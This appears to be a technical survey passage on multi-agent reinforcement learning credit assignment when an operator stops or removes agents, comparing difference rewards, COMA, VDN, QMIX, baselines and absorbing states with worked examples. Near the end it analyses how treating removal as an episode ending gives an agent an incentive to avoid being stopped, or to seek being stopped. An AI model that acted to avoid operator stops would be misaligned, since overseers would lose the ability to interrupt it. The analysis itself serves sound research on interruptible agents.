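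A fairer test used three cars and gave every version continuous steering. A default drawn from experience worked better than always using a steering angle of 0, using the mean of 32 past actions, or averaging the values of 30 to 100 sampled actions, but each version had only three training runs. Huang also proves that the subtraction adds no bias. This is true of any default that is independent of the agent's current action, so it doesn't explain why one default worked so much better than another.

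Nobody stopped any of these cars. If an operator often stopped A itself, and A's stored experience recorded the actions it executed, "do nothing" would be the default more often. If the stops were random, this would change the noise in A's feedback but not the action A prefers.

### Jobs that need several agents at once

Suppose a crate moves only if A, B and C all push, and moving it earns the team a reward of 6. If the operator stops B while A and C push, the team earns nothing, and it would also have earned nothing without A's push or without C's. A and C therefore each get a difference reward of 0, which gives them no sign that pushing would have been useful if B had pushed too.

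Moghaddasi describes a variant called D++, which adds imaginary copies of an agent and measures how the team's score changes. An imaginary second A could take B's place at the crate, which would raise the score from 0 to 6. A would then get credit for pushing even though the crate didn't move. This suits the uninterrupted target, but it works only if A can do B's job.

The agents also have to discover the combination. Zerbel and Tumer point out in *The Power of Suggestion* that even with better-designed rewards, agents rely on finding suitable joint actions by chance. If each of the three agents independently tries pushing on 10% of steps, they push together once in 1,000 steps on average. If the operator also stops B 80% of the time, they do so once in 5,000.

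### When nobody knows the reward formula

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what the shared reward would have been if the agent had acted differently, so a designer needs either the reward formula or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. The calculation also requires the teammates' executed actions. Agogino and Tumer consider agents that lack some of this information. One simple fix sets everything unknown to zero. In the joint job, this would treat B as always idle, so working would score −1 and A would idle even if nobody ever stopped B. Averaging over what B might be doing is safer. It would give A the same −0.2 as before for working at a stop rate of 0.8, and 3 if there were no stops.

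Another option is to learn the reward function from experience. Colby and colleagues gave each agent its own model, which predicts the team reward from the state and that agent's action alone. This model doesn't hold B's action fixed. With separate jobs and a stop rate of 0.4, A's model would predict a reward of 1.8 for idling, so A's credit for working would be 3.2 when B is active and 0.2 when B is stopped. The stops would add as much noise as they do to the shared reward. With the triggered stop, the model would predict 3 for idling, and A's average credit for working would be −0.4, which is correct for the interrupted target.

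Castellini and colleagues instead trained one network that takes all the agents' actions as input. They compared it with exact difference rewards on two tasks on a 10 × 10 grid, with teams of three, five and eight agents. In one task, rovers spread out to cover a set of landmarks. In the other, predators stayed close to a randomly moving prey.

In the 2020 experiments, which used ten runs per setting, the network matched exact difference rewards on the rover task with three agents but fell behind with larger teams. Its errors on randomly chosen states and actions also grew with team size. In the 2022 experiments, with 30 runs and a larger network, it generally kept up. Both methods beat all others on the rover task, but their lead shrank as the grid became crowded. On the predator task, ordinary REINFORCE with the shared reward did almost as well, probably because each predator could help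 the team without much coordination.

The researchers also added artificial errors to the rewards used in the subtraction. Random errors centred on zero did little harm, because they tended to cancel out. Replacing some of the rewards with 0 distorted the results more, especially on the rover task. A network trained on few stopped steps could easily make errors that don't cancel, since it may be wrong in the same direction every time B is stopped.

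If stops are random, even consistent errors of this kind only add noise within a single step, because they shift the credit for all of A's actions equally. Triggered stops are a bigger problem. In the triggered-stop example, the operator never stops B while A idles, so the training data has no step where both agents did nothing. But the network has to predict this case whenever A works and the operator stops B. The correct prediction is 0. If the network predicts more than 2.5, A's average credit for working becomes negative and A learns to idle. A network that ignored B's action would predict 3.

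## Do counterfactual critics and value decomposition isolate it?

Both methods isolate it only partly. A counterfactual critic gives an agent accurate credit on a step when the operator has stopped a teammate, but the values it learns also reflect the reward lost to later stops. Value decomposition usually leaves later stops out, but it divides the reward wrongly when a job needs two agents at once.

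### How COMA assigns credit

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced the best-known counterfactual critic, COMA. It applies the idea of a difference reward to long-term value instead of the reward on a single step. It needs neither a reward formula nor a simulator, because a neural network, the centralised critic, learns the values from experience. Training repeats four steps:

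1. The agents play an episode, each choosing actions from its own history. The training software records the state, everyone's actions and the shared reward.
2. The critic learns to estimate Q(s, **a**), the return to expect after joint action **a** in state s.
3. For each agent i, the software subtracts a counterfactual baseline, which averages over agent i's possible actions and holds its teammates' actions fixed. The result is the agent's advantage:

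   Aᵢ(s, **a**) = Q(s, **a**) − Σ_c πᵢ(c | hᵢ) Q(s, ⟨**a**₋ᵢ, c⟩)

4. Each agent makes its action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

   ψ ← ψ + α Aᵢ(s, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The agents don't need the critic once training is over.

The advantage has the same form as the aristocrat utility, but it uses long-term values, so it also credits actions whose rewards come later. In the gate example, where summed difference rewards give A nothing, COMA's critic assigns a value of 3 to opening the gate and 0 to leaving it shut, so A learns to open it.

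Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on four small StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. COMA won between 47% and 87% of games, depending on the battle. A version with the same kind of critic but an ordinary baseline, the average value of the state, did worse in every battle, winning between 39% and 83%. The better of two versions with a separate critic for each agent won between 27% and 63%.

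### Stops now and stops later

The paper doesn't cover outside stops, but its formulas can be applied to them. In the joint job, a critic that receives B's executed action can learn that working is worth 4 with B and 0 without B. Each update then gives A the correct credit for that step. At a stop rate of 0.8, these credits favour idling on average, as they did with the aristocrat utility.

Later stops have a different effect. Suppose A can prepare a job, for a reward of -0.5, or skip it, for a reward of 0. If A prepares the job, the reward on the next step is 4 if B is present and 0 if the operator has stopped B. The stop rate is 0.9, and rewards are not discounted.

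COMA trains its critic on-policy, from the returns that the current team earns, including returns reduced by stops. Preparing leads to a total of 3.5 when B is present and −0.5 when B isn't, so the critic learns a value of

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.1

The training method, TD(λ), blends the rewards observed over several steps with the critic's estimates of later rewards. In this example, every blend gives the same average.

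COMA's counterfactual baseline can't remove the effect, because it changes only A's action. Skipping the job is worth 0 whatever happens to B, so COMA compares −0.1 for doing the job with 0 for skipping it, and A learns to skip. Including B's first-step action in the critic's input doesn't help either, because the relevant stop happens later.

Joint-action Q-learning assumes that the team will take the best joint action on the next step, so it values preparing at −0.5 + 4 = 3.5, and A prepares. The correct value of preparing is 3.5 for the uninterrupted target and −0.1 for the interrupted one.

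A designer who wants COMA to learn the uninterrupted target could make two changes. First, the critic could estimate the value of the next step from the actions that the agents' own policies choose, as Safe Sarsa does, and use only one step of observed reward at a time. Second, the software could give the critic B's chosen action instead of the executed one when it calculates A's advantage. In the joint job, the critic would then estimate 4 for A working and 1 for A idling, even on a step when the operator stopped B. Unlike a difference reward, the critic doesn't need a reward formula for this substitution, because it can learn the value of 4 from the steps on which B worked.

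Critics introduce their own errors. Castellini and colleagues point out that a critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its training targets shift as those estimates change. A changing stop rate would shift the targets further.

### When A causes the stop

In the triggered-stop case, where A's work makes the operator stop B 80% of the time, COMA gives the same result as a difference reward. Working scores 2 points higher than idling whether or not the operator stopped B, so A learns to work.

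Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming that the joint policy is a product of the agents' separate policies. Random stops fit this assumption because they only change the probabilities of B's actions, but a triggered stop violates it because B's executed action then depends on what A does on the same step.

If the operator reacts one step later, A's work still adds 2, but the stop falls on the next step, when B would have earned the 3. The critic's on-policy values include that loss, so working is worth 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6 and idling is worth 3. The one-step delay therefore reverses what A learns under COMA, and A learns to idle, even though the operator's rule and the reward lost to a stop are unchanged.

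### Why a centralised critic doesn't remove the averaging

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that giving a critic access to everyone's actions does not remove A's need to average over what its teammates did. Once the critics have converged, a centralised critic and a separate critic for each agent produce the same average policy update, provided that they work from the agents' histories. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the separate critic converges to the average of the centralised one.

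In the joint job, the centralised critic's value for working is either 4 or 0, depending on whether the operator has stopped B, while A's separate critic learns a single value of 0.8. But A's policy can't depend on whether B has been stopped, so the updates based on 4 and 0 average out to the update based on 0.8.

Lyu and colleagues also prove that centralised critics make policy updates noisier. This example fits their result, because the separate critic gives a steady 0.8 while the centralised one alternates between 4 and 0. But the centralised values may be easier to learn in practice, and they would stay correct for this step if the stop rate changed, whereas 0.8 would have to be relearned. Across a wide range of benchmarks, the researchers found no significant difference between the types of critic on most tasks.

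Critics that use the state but not the agents' histories can discourage agents from gathering useful information. Suppose A can give up 0.1 of reward to check whether the operator has stopped B before starting on the joint job. At a stop rate of 0.8, A earns an average of 1.6 if it checks and 1 if it idles without checking, so it should check. But checking changes only A's memory, not the state. A critic that estimates later rewards from the next state alone gives the same estimate either way, so checking appears to lose 0.1. Lyu and colleagues advise against such critics in tasks where agents have to seek out information, and recommend critics that use both the state and the histories.

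### Splitting the team's value into a sum

Value decomposition takes a different approach and learns one value per agent from the shared reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use a simple sum:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

VDN splits the team's value function into one part per agent and trains the parts together so that their sum predicts the team's return. Each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own part. VDN was designed partly to deal with the misleading rewards that come from teammates' unobserved behaviour, including stops.

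VDN handles the separate jobs perfectly because their reward, 2a + 3b, is already a sum. When the operator stops B, VDN assigns the missing 3 to B's part. Working is still worth 2 more than idling for A, and once the values are accurate, stops add no noise.

The joint job isn't a sum, so VDN can only approximate it. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derive the best additive fit. If every agent sees the full state and the agents' recorded actions are independent of each other, agent i's part is

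Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y | s, aᵢ] − ((n − 1) / n) E[y | s]

Here y is the training target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next step. The averages are over the actions in the data. A term that doesn't depend on the action can also shift between agents, but it doesn't affect which actions they prefer. Wang and colleagues interpret the formula as a built-in counterfactual baseline, similar to COMA's.

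In the joint job with random stops, the formula values A's work at 4(1 − θ) − 1 more than idling. At a stop rate of θ = 0.8, this difference is −0.2, the same as for an independent learner. If A tries both actions equally often, the fitted sum predicts 2.4 when both agents work, although they earn 4, and 2.6 when B works and A idles, although the team earns only 1.

### Which action the data records

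How VDN handles a triggered stop depends on whether the records contain B's executed action. If they do, the reward is again exactly 2a + 3b, and VDN correctly credits A's work with 2. The agents' recorded actions are no longer independent, so Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't apply, but it isn't needed because a sum fits every step perfectly.

If the records contain B's chosen action instead, B appears to have worked every time. B's part can't explain why the reward was sometimes 3 points lower, so the decomposition assigns the loss to A's part. The average is then 2.6 when A works and 3 when A idles, so A's work gets a credit of −0.4. Under the uninterrupted target this is an error, and an easy one to make because an agent's own software naturally logs the action its policy selected.

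When the actions aren't independent and the reward isn't a sum, an agent's credit can depend heavily on a case that hardly ever occurs. Suppose the operator stops B 80% of the time when A works on the joint job and never when A idles. The data then lacks the case where both agents do nothing. A sum can match the three remaining cases exactly, and it credits A's work with 3, compared with −0.2 when stops are random. If B also idled by its own choice 5% of the time, the missing case would appear in the data and the credit would fall to about 2.1.

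### Monotonic mixing

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which replaces the sum with a mixing network that can combine the agents' values more flexibly. Raising an agent's value must never lower the team's value, which guarantees that the team gets its highest estimated value when each agent picks its own best action. Another network sets the mixing weights from the state, so the combination can change when the state shows that an operator has stopped an agent. Each agent's network also takes the agent's previous action as input, and the researchers specify that this must be the action it executed.

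QMIX still can't represent the joint job exactly. A should work if B works and idle if B is stopped, but A has only one ranking of its two actions, and the mixing network can't reverse it.

The best fit under this restriction can be worked out by comparing the two possible rankings. Suppose A tries both actions equally often.

- If A ranks working first, the fit is perfect when B works. When B is stopped, the best it can do is to give both actions a value of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 each time. The average squared error is 0.25θ.
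- If A ranks idling first, the fit is perfect when B is stopped. When B works, both actions get 2.5, which is wrong by 1.5, and the average squared error is 2.25(1 − θ).

QMIX has less error when it ranks working above idling, until the stop rate reaches 0.9. But if the stops continue, the team earns more when A idles once the rate passes 0.75. Between 0.75 and 0.9, the best-fitting QMIX keeps A working when it should idle. Real training might not find the best fit, so the switch to idling could happen at a different rate.

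Some methods can represent any team value for which the agents' individual best actions together make up the best joint action. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough exploration and full information, an idealised method of this kind converges to the optimal values. It would learn the correct 4, 1 and 0 for the joint job, and A would work at any stop rate, as joint-action learners do. Wang and colleagues found that two practical versions, QTRAN and QPLEX, did well when learning from stored StarCraft data, but Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent learners on fairly easy maps.

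### How value decomposition treats later stops

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) explains that VDN and QMIX are forms of Q-learning. Their training target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q_tot(s′, **a**′), which assumes that the agents take the best joint action on the next step. In the preparation example, B's best action is to be present for the job, so preparing is valued at 3.5, even though the operator stops B 90% of the time.

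This again requires B's executed action. If B is recorded as having worked every time, the job appears to yield 0.4 on average, and preparing is worth −0.1.

The way a designer implements the stop also matters. In Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft benchmark, the environment gives each agent a list of available actions, and a dead unit can only do nothing. An operator could stop B in the same way, by leaving "do nothing" as its only available action. If the learner applies that limit when it looks for the best next joint action, it can't assume that B will work. Q-learning then accounts for the stop as part of the environment, and the target is 3.5 on 10% of steps and −0.5 on the rest, which averages −0.1.

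The table compares A's preferred action with its alternative under each method. A positive number means A works or prepares, and a negative number means it doesn't.

| Method | Joint job, stop rate 0.8 | Triggered stop | Preparing, stop rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted target | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Interrupted target | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Independent Q-learning | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| COMA, executed actions | −0.2 | 2 | −0.1 |
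| VDN, executed actions | −0.2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| VDN, chosen actions | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Joint-action Q-learning | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |

COMA and VDN with executed actions each match one target in some columns and the other target in others. A team trained with either method could therefore behave in one situation as if stops had ended and in another as if they would continue.

Errors in valuing a joint task can also affect earlier decisions. Rashid and colleagues showed this with a game in which one agent first chooses which of two games to play next. The first always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents pick the second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The agents acted completely at random during training. VDN estimated the best reward in the second game at about 6.5, so it chose the first game and received 7. QMIX estimated that reward correctly, chose the second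 game and received 8.

VDN's values can even grow without limit. Wang and colleagues showed this in a two-state task, with training data from random actions and γ above 0.8. The values stayed stable when the agents followed their current policies at least 90% of the time. But when an operator often stops agents, the data also fills with actions that their policies wouldn't choose, so this remedy may not work.

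### Putting a stop flag in the baseline

Policy gradient methods offer a simpler way to deal with the noise from stops. The baseline can also use information that became available after the agent acted, such as a record of who was stopped.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with a soccer player, Alice, who plays badly but wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. An ordinary policy gradient makes all of Alice's mistakes more likely. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill already predicts a win, so Alice gets almost no credit for it.

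A stop is the same situation in reverse. If the baseline included a flag for robot B, the expected return for the button-task run without B would be −14 instead of 6, and each of robot A's moves would get an advantage of about 0 instead of −20.

The extra information a baseline uses must be independent of the agent's action, given what the agent knew at the time. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged and never makes the advantage estimates noisier. Suppose A works half the time in the separate jobs, with a stop rate of 0.4. Without a flag, working gets an advantage of 2.2 when B is active and −0.8 when B is stopped. With a flag, working always gets 1 and idling always gets −1.

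*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) measured the benefit with other kinds of outside events. Their program sent incoming jobs to one of two servers, and its reward depended heavily on how many jobs happened to arrive. Including the recorded arrivals in the baseline cut the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and improved the final test reward by 33%.

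Such a baseline removes noise but not the average effect of stops. In the joint job at a stop rate of 0.8, A still learns to idle, though more smoothly. A designer who wants the uninterrupted target still needs pruning or a similar method.

A triggered stop breaks the rule because the flag carries information about A's action. If the operator stops B only when A works, the baseline for stopped steps is 2, which is also what the team earns on them. A therefore gets an advantage of 0 and isn't penalized for the stop. If A works half the time, the overall advantage of working over idling is 0.67, compared with −0.4 under the interrupted target and 2 under the uninterrupted one. Mesnard and colleagues describe a similar failure as learned helplessness, in which an agent whose baseline contains too much information about its own action treats every outcome as luck.

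They also give a correction, which multiplies the baseline by the action's original probability divided by its probability once the extra information is known. The correction is valid only if the information doesn't rule out any action. In the triggered stop, a stop rules out idling because it happens only when A works. If the operator instead stopped B 90% of the time when A works and 40% when A idles, the correction would be valid, and its multipliers would reach 3.5.

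When a program decides whether a stop takes effect, there is a cleaner solution. The program can draw a random number on every step, whether or not anyone tries to stop B, and the baseline can use that number instead of the flag. A's action can't influence the draw. In the triggered stop, suppose the draw permits a stop 80% of the time:

- If it permits one, working earns 2 and idling earns 3. The baseline is 2.5, so working gets −0.5 and idling gets 0.5.
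- If it doesn't, working earns 5 and idling earns 3. The baseline is 4, so working gets 1 and idling gets −1.

Working averages −0.2 and idling 0.2, a gap of −0.4, which is correct for the interrupted target.

If stops depend on where the agents are, A's action now can affect who is stopped later, so A's baseline should leave out future stop flags, though it should still include future random draws.

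### Shapley values and absent teammates

A difference reward measures what one agent added to the actual team. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages the agent's contribution over that team and every possible smaller one. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) lists the properties that make it attractive: the credits add up to the team's total, equal contributions get equal credit, and an agent that contributes nothing gets nothing. Difference rewards don't add up in this way. When both agents work on the joint job, A's difference reward is 3 and B's is 4, for a sum of 7, but the team earns only 3 more than if both had idled.

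The Shapley value already averages over teams with and without B, so if the operator also stops B during training, A's credits count B's absence twice. When both agents work on the joint job, A's work adds 3 alongside B and would lose 1 without B, so its Shapley credit is the average, 1. When the operator has stopped B, the credit is −1. If A learns directly from these credits, it switches to idling at a stop rate of 0.5, although the team does better if A works until the rate reaches 0.75.

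Computing the Shapley value also takes many comparisons. Garrido-Merchán counts 2ⁿ⁻¹ for each agent, or 512 in a team of ten, so practical methods use a random sample. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, 2025) trains the credits to satisfy the Shapley value's defining properties, which avoids estimating how every smaller team would perform. That method is for teams in which the designer controls only some of the agents. Random stops could make the usual estimates easier, since the learner sees how some of the smaller teams perform.

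Any such calculation has to specify what an absent agent does. Cohen, Teng and colleagues avoid this choice in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by giving a COMA-style critic input from only the agents that are still active. For teams of language models, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) lists several stand-ins, including no action at all and the output of a frozen reference model. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent's contribution and compares the results. It presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but a single comparison with the rest of the team in place is a difference reward. To measure the effect of an operator's stop, the calculation should use a stand-in that does whatever the operator makes the agent do. Using a frozen model that keeps working would instead measure how much better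 the agent is than its replacement.

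## How is credit assigned when an agent is removed for the rest of an episode?

An agent's actions can keep earning rewards for its team after the agent is removed. If the training software stops counting rewards for an agent when the agent is removed, it undervalues those actions. Agents often share a neural network, so this mistake can also change what the remaining agents learn. The usual remedy is to keep crediting the removed agent with the team's rewards until the episode ends.

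Cohen and colleagues named this problem posthumous credit assignment. In their test task, Dungeon Escape, five agents have to get out of a room, and a dragon holds the key to the door. An agent can kill the dragon only by running into it, which removes both of them from the episode. A teammate can then pick up the key and leave, which earns the team a reward of 1, but the agent that killed the dragon is no longer there to receive it.

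Suppose the team can expect a reward of 0.8 once the dragon is dead and 0.2 while it is alive, ignoring discounting. If an agent's return ends when it runs into the dragon, doing so is worth 0 and keeping away is worth 0.2, so the agent learns to keep away. If its return also includes the team's later rewards, running into the dragon is worth 0.8, so the agent learns to do that instead.

### Absorbing states

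Most training software continues the return by moving the removed agent into an absorbing state, a placeholder where it stays until the episode ends. Two conditions define this state. Whatever agent i does there, its next observation is the placeholder again:

p(oᵢ_abs | oᵢ_abs, aᵢ) = 1 for every action aᵢ

Its actions also have no effect on anything else, so the next state depends only on the other agents:

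P(s′ | s, **a**) = P(s′ | s, **a**₋ᵢ)

The shared reward still arrives on every step, and the learning rule can carry its value back from the placeholder that replaces the removed agent to that agent's last real action. Formally, the team never changes size, so the task is an ordinary Dec-POMDP and existing algorithms work without modification.

A standard centralised critic is a neural network with a fixed number of inputs, so placeholders have to fill the places of missing agents, and the network has to learn to ignore them. Cohen and colleagues measured this difficulty in a small task without reinforcement learning. A network had to compute the mean of up to ten random numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. When a sample had fewer than ten, the researchers filled the empty places with zeros and shuffled the order so that any place could be empty. For example, if the real numbers were 0.3 and 0.5,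 the correct answer was 0.4, but averaging all ten inputs would give 0.08.

The network learned more slowly when samples could contain more placeholders, as when they held 2 to 10 real numbers rather than 8 to 10. A network with attention received only the real numbers and did much better. Attention is a type of layer that accepts any number of inputs and learns how they relate to one another. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

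Using −1 or 1 as the placeholder gave similar results to using 0, but 0.4 made the task impossible to solve fully because it could also be an actual data value. A team's placeholder likewise must not match anything an active agent could observe. The task was much easier when every sample had the same number of placeholders, so most of the difficulty seems to come from variation in that number.

A removed agent's placeholder also looks the same whether its team is about to succeed or fail. In Dungeon Escape, the rewards that follow it may add up to 1 or 0, and a critic that receives only the placeholder can at best predict the average. Placeholders also have to be stored and sent, so once more than half of a group has gone, most of the data that the software stores and sends describes agents that no longer affect anything.

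### A critic that receives only the active agents

Cohen and colleagues built MA-POCA, a version of COMA that needs no placeholders. One network converts each active agent's observation into a list of numbers, an attention layer relates the lists to one another, and the software averages the results into one list of fixed length. The critic estimates the team's value from that list, so it can handle five agents on one step and four on the next.

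The critic's training targets can span a removal. A target that looks n steps ahead has the form

G⁽ⁿ⁾ = r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ V(agents active after n steps)

and training blends targets for different values of n. If an agent disappears during those n steps, the survivors' expected rewards still count towards the actions it took before.

Each agent also has its own baseline. A second network learns to predict the same target from the observations of all active agents and the actions of all of them except that agent. Its prediction therefore averages over what that agent might have done. Unlike COMA's baseline, which sums over a list of possible actions, this one also works when actions are continuous. In the Dungeon Escape example, an agent that runs into the dragon half the time has a baseline of 0.5. Running into the dragon has an advantage of 0.3, and keeping away has an advantage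 of −0.3.

Leaving missing agents out of the critic's input also helps their teammates, because it gives the critic the same information as a stop flag. If robot B is off from the start of the button task, the critic receives only robot A's observation and can learn to predict the lower reward, so A's moves aren't blamed for it. The baseline can validly use this information even if an agent's earlier action caused the removal, because it describes who is active before anyone acts. The removal still causes a sudden fall in the team's expected value, which lowers the advantages of actions taken on that step and shortly before it. If removals are random, this misplaced blame averages out over many runs.

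The researchers compared MA-POCA with COMA and with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Their PPO agents learned independently. Each method had ten training runs on each of four tasks:

- In Collaborative Push Block, three agents push five blocks of different sizes into a goal area.
- In Simple Spread, agents cover a set of targets without colliding.
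- In Baton Pass, an agent collects food and presses a button, which creates another agent that can collect the next piece.
- In Dungeon Escape, one agent has to sacrifice itself so that the others can get the key.

In the first two tasks, where the number of agents never changes, MA-POCA learned slightly faster than COMA. In Baton Pass and Dungeon Escape it learned much faster, with less variation between runs, although COMA eventually found the best policy too. PPO settled on a worse policy in all four tasks. In Dungeon Escape, its agents learned to use the key when they saw it but not to kill the dragon to get it. They escaped about half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident, and their average reward fell during training as they learned to avoid the dragon.

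COMA also gave removed agents credit for later rewards, using a placeholder of zeros, so its slower learning came from how its critic received inputs, not from a lack of posthumous credit. PPO did lack that credit, but it also lacked a centralised critic and did badly even when no agents were removed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the missing credit. PPO's growing avoidance of the dragon is better evidence of that effect, because an agent whose return ends at the collision would learn to avoid the dragon.

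### Dead units in StarCraft

Much of the research on cooperative learning uses a set of small StarCraft II battles introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). Each agent controls one unit, and the team earns a shared reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. A battle continues until one army is dead or time runs out, so a unit that dies early can remain in the data for a long time. A dead unit's only available action is "no-op", which does nothing, and living units can't use it. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same restriction in a recent, harder set of battles.

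Living teammates get little information about a death. *SMAClite* (2023) explains that an agent's observation contains zeros in place of a unit's details if the unit is dead or out of sight. An agent therefore can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight, much as robot A can't tell whether robot B is off or still walking to its button.

The critic needs an input for the dead unit as well. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested four options with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a centralised critic:

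- Death masking replaces the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros and the agent's ID.
- A plain mask uses zeros without the ID.
- Leaving the input alone keeps the information about the rest of the battle, although details specific to the dead agent become zero.
- Dropping the dead agent's steps removes them from its training data and adds the team's later rewards to the agent's final reward.

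Death masking clearly outperformed leaving a dead agent's input unchanged or dropping the steps after its death. Including the agent's ID in the mask mattered most on a map where agents may need to take on different roles. Agents were dead on only about 20% of steps on most maps, so a critic with unmasked inputs has to learn about many unusual situations from few examples. With a death mask, the critic has to learn only one average value for each dead agent, and its predictions were more accurate on the vast majority of maps.

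Yu and colleagues point out that dropping the steps after an agent is removed is correct in theory, because the agent's final reward includes everything it would have been credited with. But that reward then depends on all the luck in the rest of the battle. MAPPO normally reduces such noise by replacing some later rewards with the critic's estimates, which it can't do once those rewards have been added together.

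Cohen and colleagues see using a single placeholder for many different outcomes as a weakness, while Yu and colleagues see having only one input to learn as an advantage. Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with a placeholder of zeros but not with zeros plus an ID, so their experiments don't settle the disagreement.

The StarCraft battles may also make deaths unusually easy to handle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their ID and the current time step. These agents won as often as agents with normal observations on several maps, and they failed to learn a good policy on only four. If battles unfold in much the same way each time, a critic can rely on an average of what follows a death. An operator's stops would probably be harder to predict.

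SMACv2 would be a better test because it varies the units and their starting positions from one battle to the next. However, Ellis and colleagues explain in the 2023 SMACv2 supplement that they didn't use Yu and colleagues' changes to the inputs, which had been built into the original benchmark's code and made it too complicated to manage.

### Ending a return or continuing it

Suppose a team earns 1 per step indefinitely, the discount factor is 0.9, and an operator removes agent B with a probability of 10% after each step. If the team keeps earning 1 per step without B, and B's return continues with the team's, B's value is

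1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If the software treats the removal as the end of B's return, each future reward counts only if B is still active. The value V then satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives

V = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

The team's rewards are the same in both cases, but the ending makes B's situation look little more than half as good, just as lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.81 would.

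Reinforcement learning software usually offers another option, truncation, which is meant for time limits. The software ends the record early but adds the critic's estimate of what would have followed from the last observation. If that observation doesn't show the removal, the estimate is for a future in which B is still active.

The table compares the three treatments, including a case where losing B lowers the team's reward to 0.8 per step.

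| Treatment of B's removal | B's value if the team still earns 1 per step | B's value if the team then earns 0.8 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ending | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Continued return | 10 | 9.05 |
| Truncation | 10 | 10 |

Continuing to count the team's rewards after an agent is removed gives the interrupted target, and treating the removal as a truncation gives the uninterrupted target. Treating the removal as the end of the episode gives neither, unless the removal also stops the team from receiving any more reward.

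Treating removal as an ending can also give an agent a strong reason to avoid being stopped. Suppose B could work at another site, worth 6, where the team would earn only 0.6 per step but the operator would never remove anyone. B would prefer that site if removals counted as endings, but not under either of the other treatments. If the team instead loses points on every step, treating removal as an ending gives B a reason to get itself stopped, because it spares B the remaining losses.

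A designer can easily cut off a removed agent's credit by accident. PettingZoo, a software library for multi-agent tasks, removes an agent from its list of active agents after either termination or truncation, according to its *Basic Usage* documentation. PettingZoo's *Supersuit Wrappers* describes an add-on called "black death" for algorithms that need a fixed number of agents. It keeps a dead agent in place but sets its observations and rewards to zero, so the agent gets no credit for what its team earns later unless the designer supplies the team's reward separately.

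Llanes, Jensen and Coogan (2026), in *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, train teams of robots in which a collision can deactivate an agent partway through an episode. Their method combines masked observations and states, an agent ID and a flag that shows whether the agent is active. It also stops using the critic's estimates of later rewards once an agent is inactive, which ends the agent's return unless the software credits it with those rewards in some other way.

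*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead continues the return after an agent dies. Its agents learn to fight StarCraft battles partly from short sequences that a learned model of the game generates. Dead agents keep their places in the team, and the critic keeps learning from the rewards after their deaths, but the policy learns only from steps on which an agent could act. Rewards stop when the whole team is dead. The method matched or beat the best alternative on four of eight maps, but its ablation experiments varied other parts of the design, so they don't show how much the treatment of deaths contributed.

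### How the error reaches teammates

If every agent had its own networks, coding B's removal as an ending would directly distort only B's values and would affect teammates only through changes in B's behaviour. But many teams share networks because doing so can improve performance. Yu and colleagues found that shared networks had a higher win rate than separate ones on all ten StarCraft maps they compared. On the MMM2 map, the win rate was 91% with shared networks and 13% with separate ones.

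Suppose agents A and B can each either earn the team 1 point immediately or start a longer job that earns the team 4 points ten steps later. The team gets those 4 points even if the agent that started the job has been removed. At a discount factor of 0.9, the long job is worth 4 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.39, so both agents should start it. The operator never removes A but removes B with 10% probability at each step, and the software treats removal as the end of B's episode. For B, the long job then appears to be worth only 4 × 0.81¹⁰ = 0.49.

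If A and B share a critic that can't tell them apart, B's endings also lower A's estimates. With equal amounts of data from both agents, 5% of the critic's training steps are endings. If the critic learns from one step at a time, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and it values the long job at 0.84, so A prefers the immediate point even though the operator never removes A.

This happens when the learning method uses the critic's estimates in place of later rewards. If it instead uses complete returns and subtracts the critic's estimate only as a baseline, A's preference stays correct on average, because a baseline doesn't change the average update.

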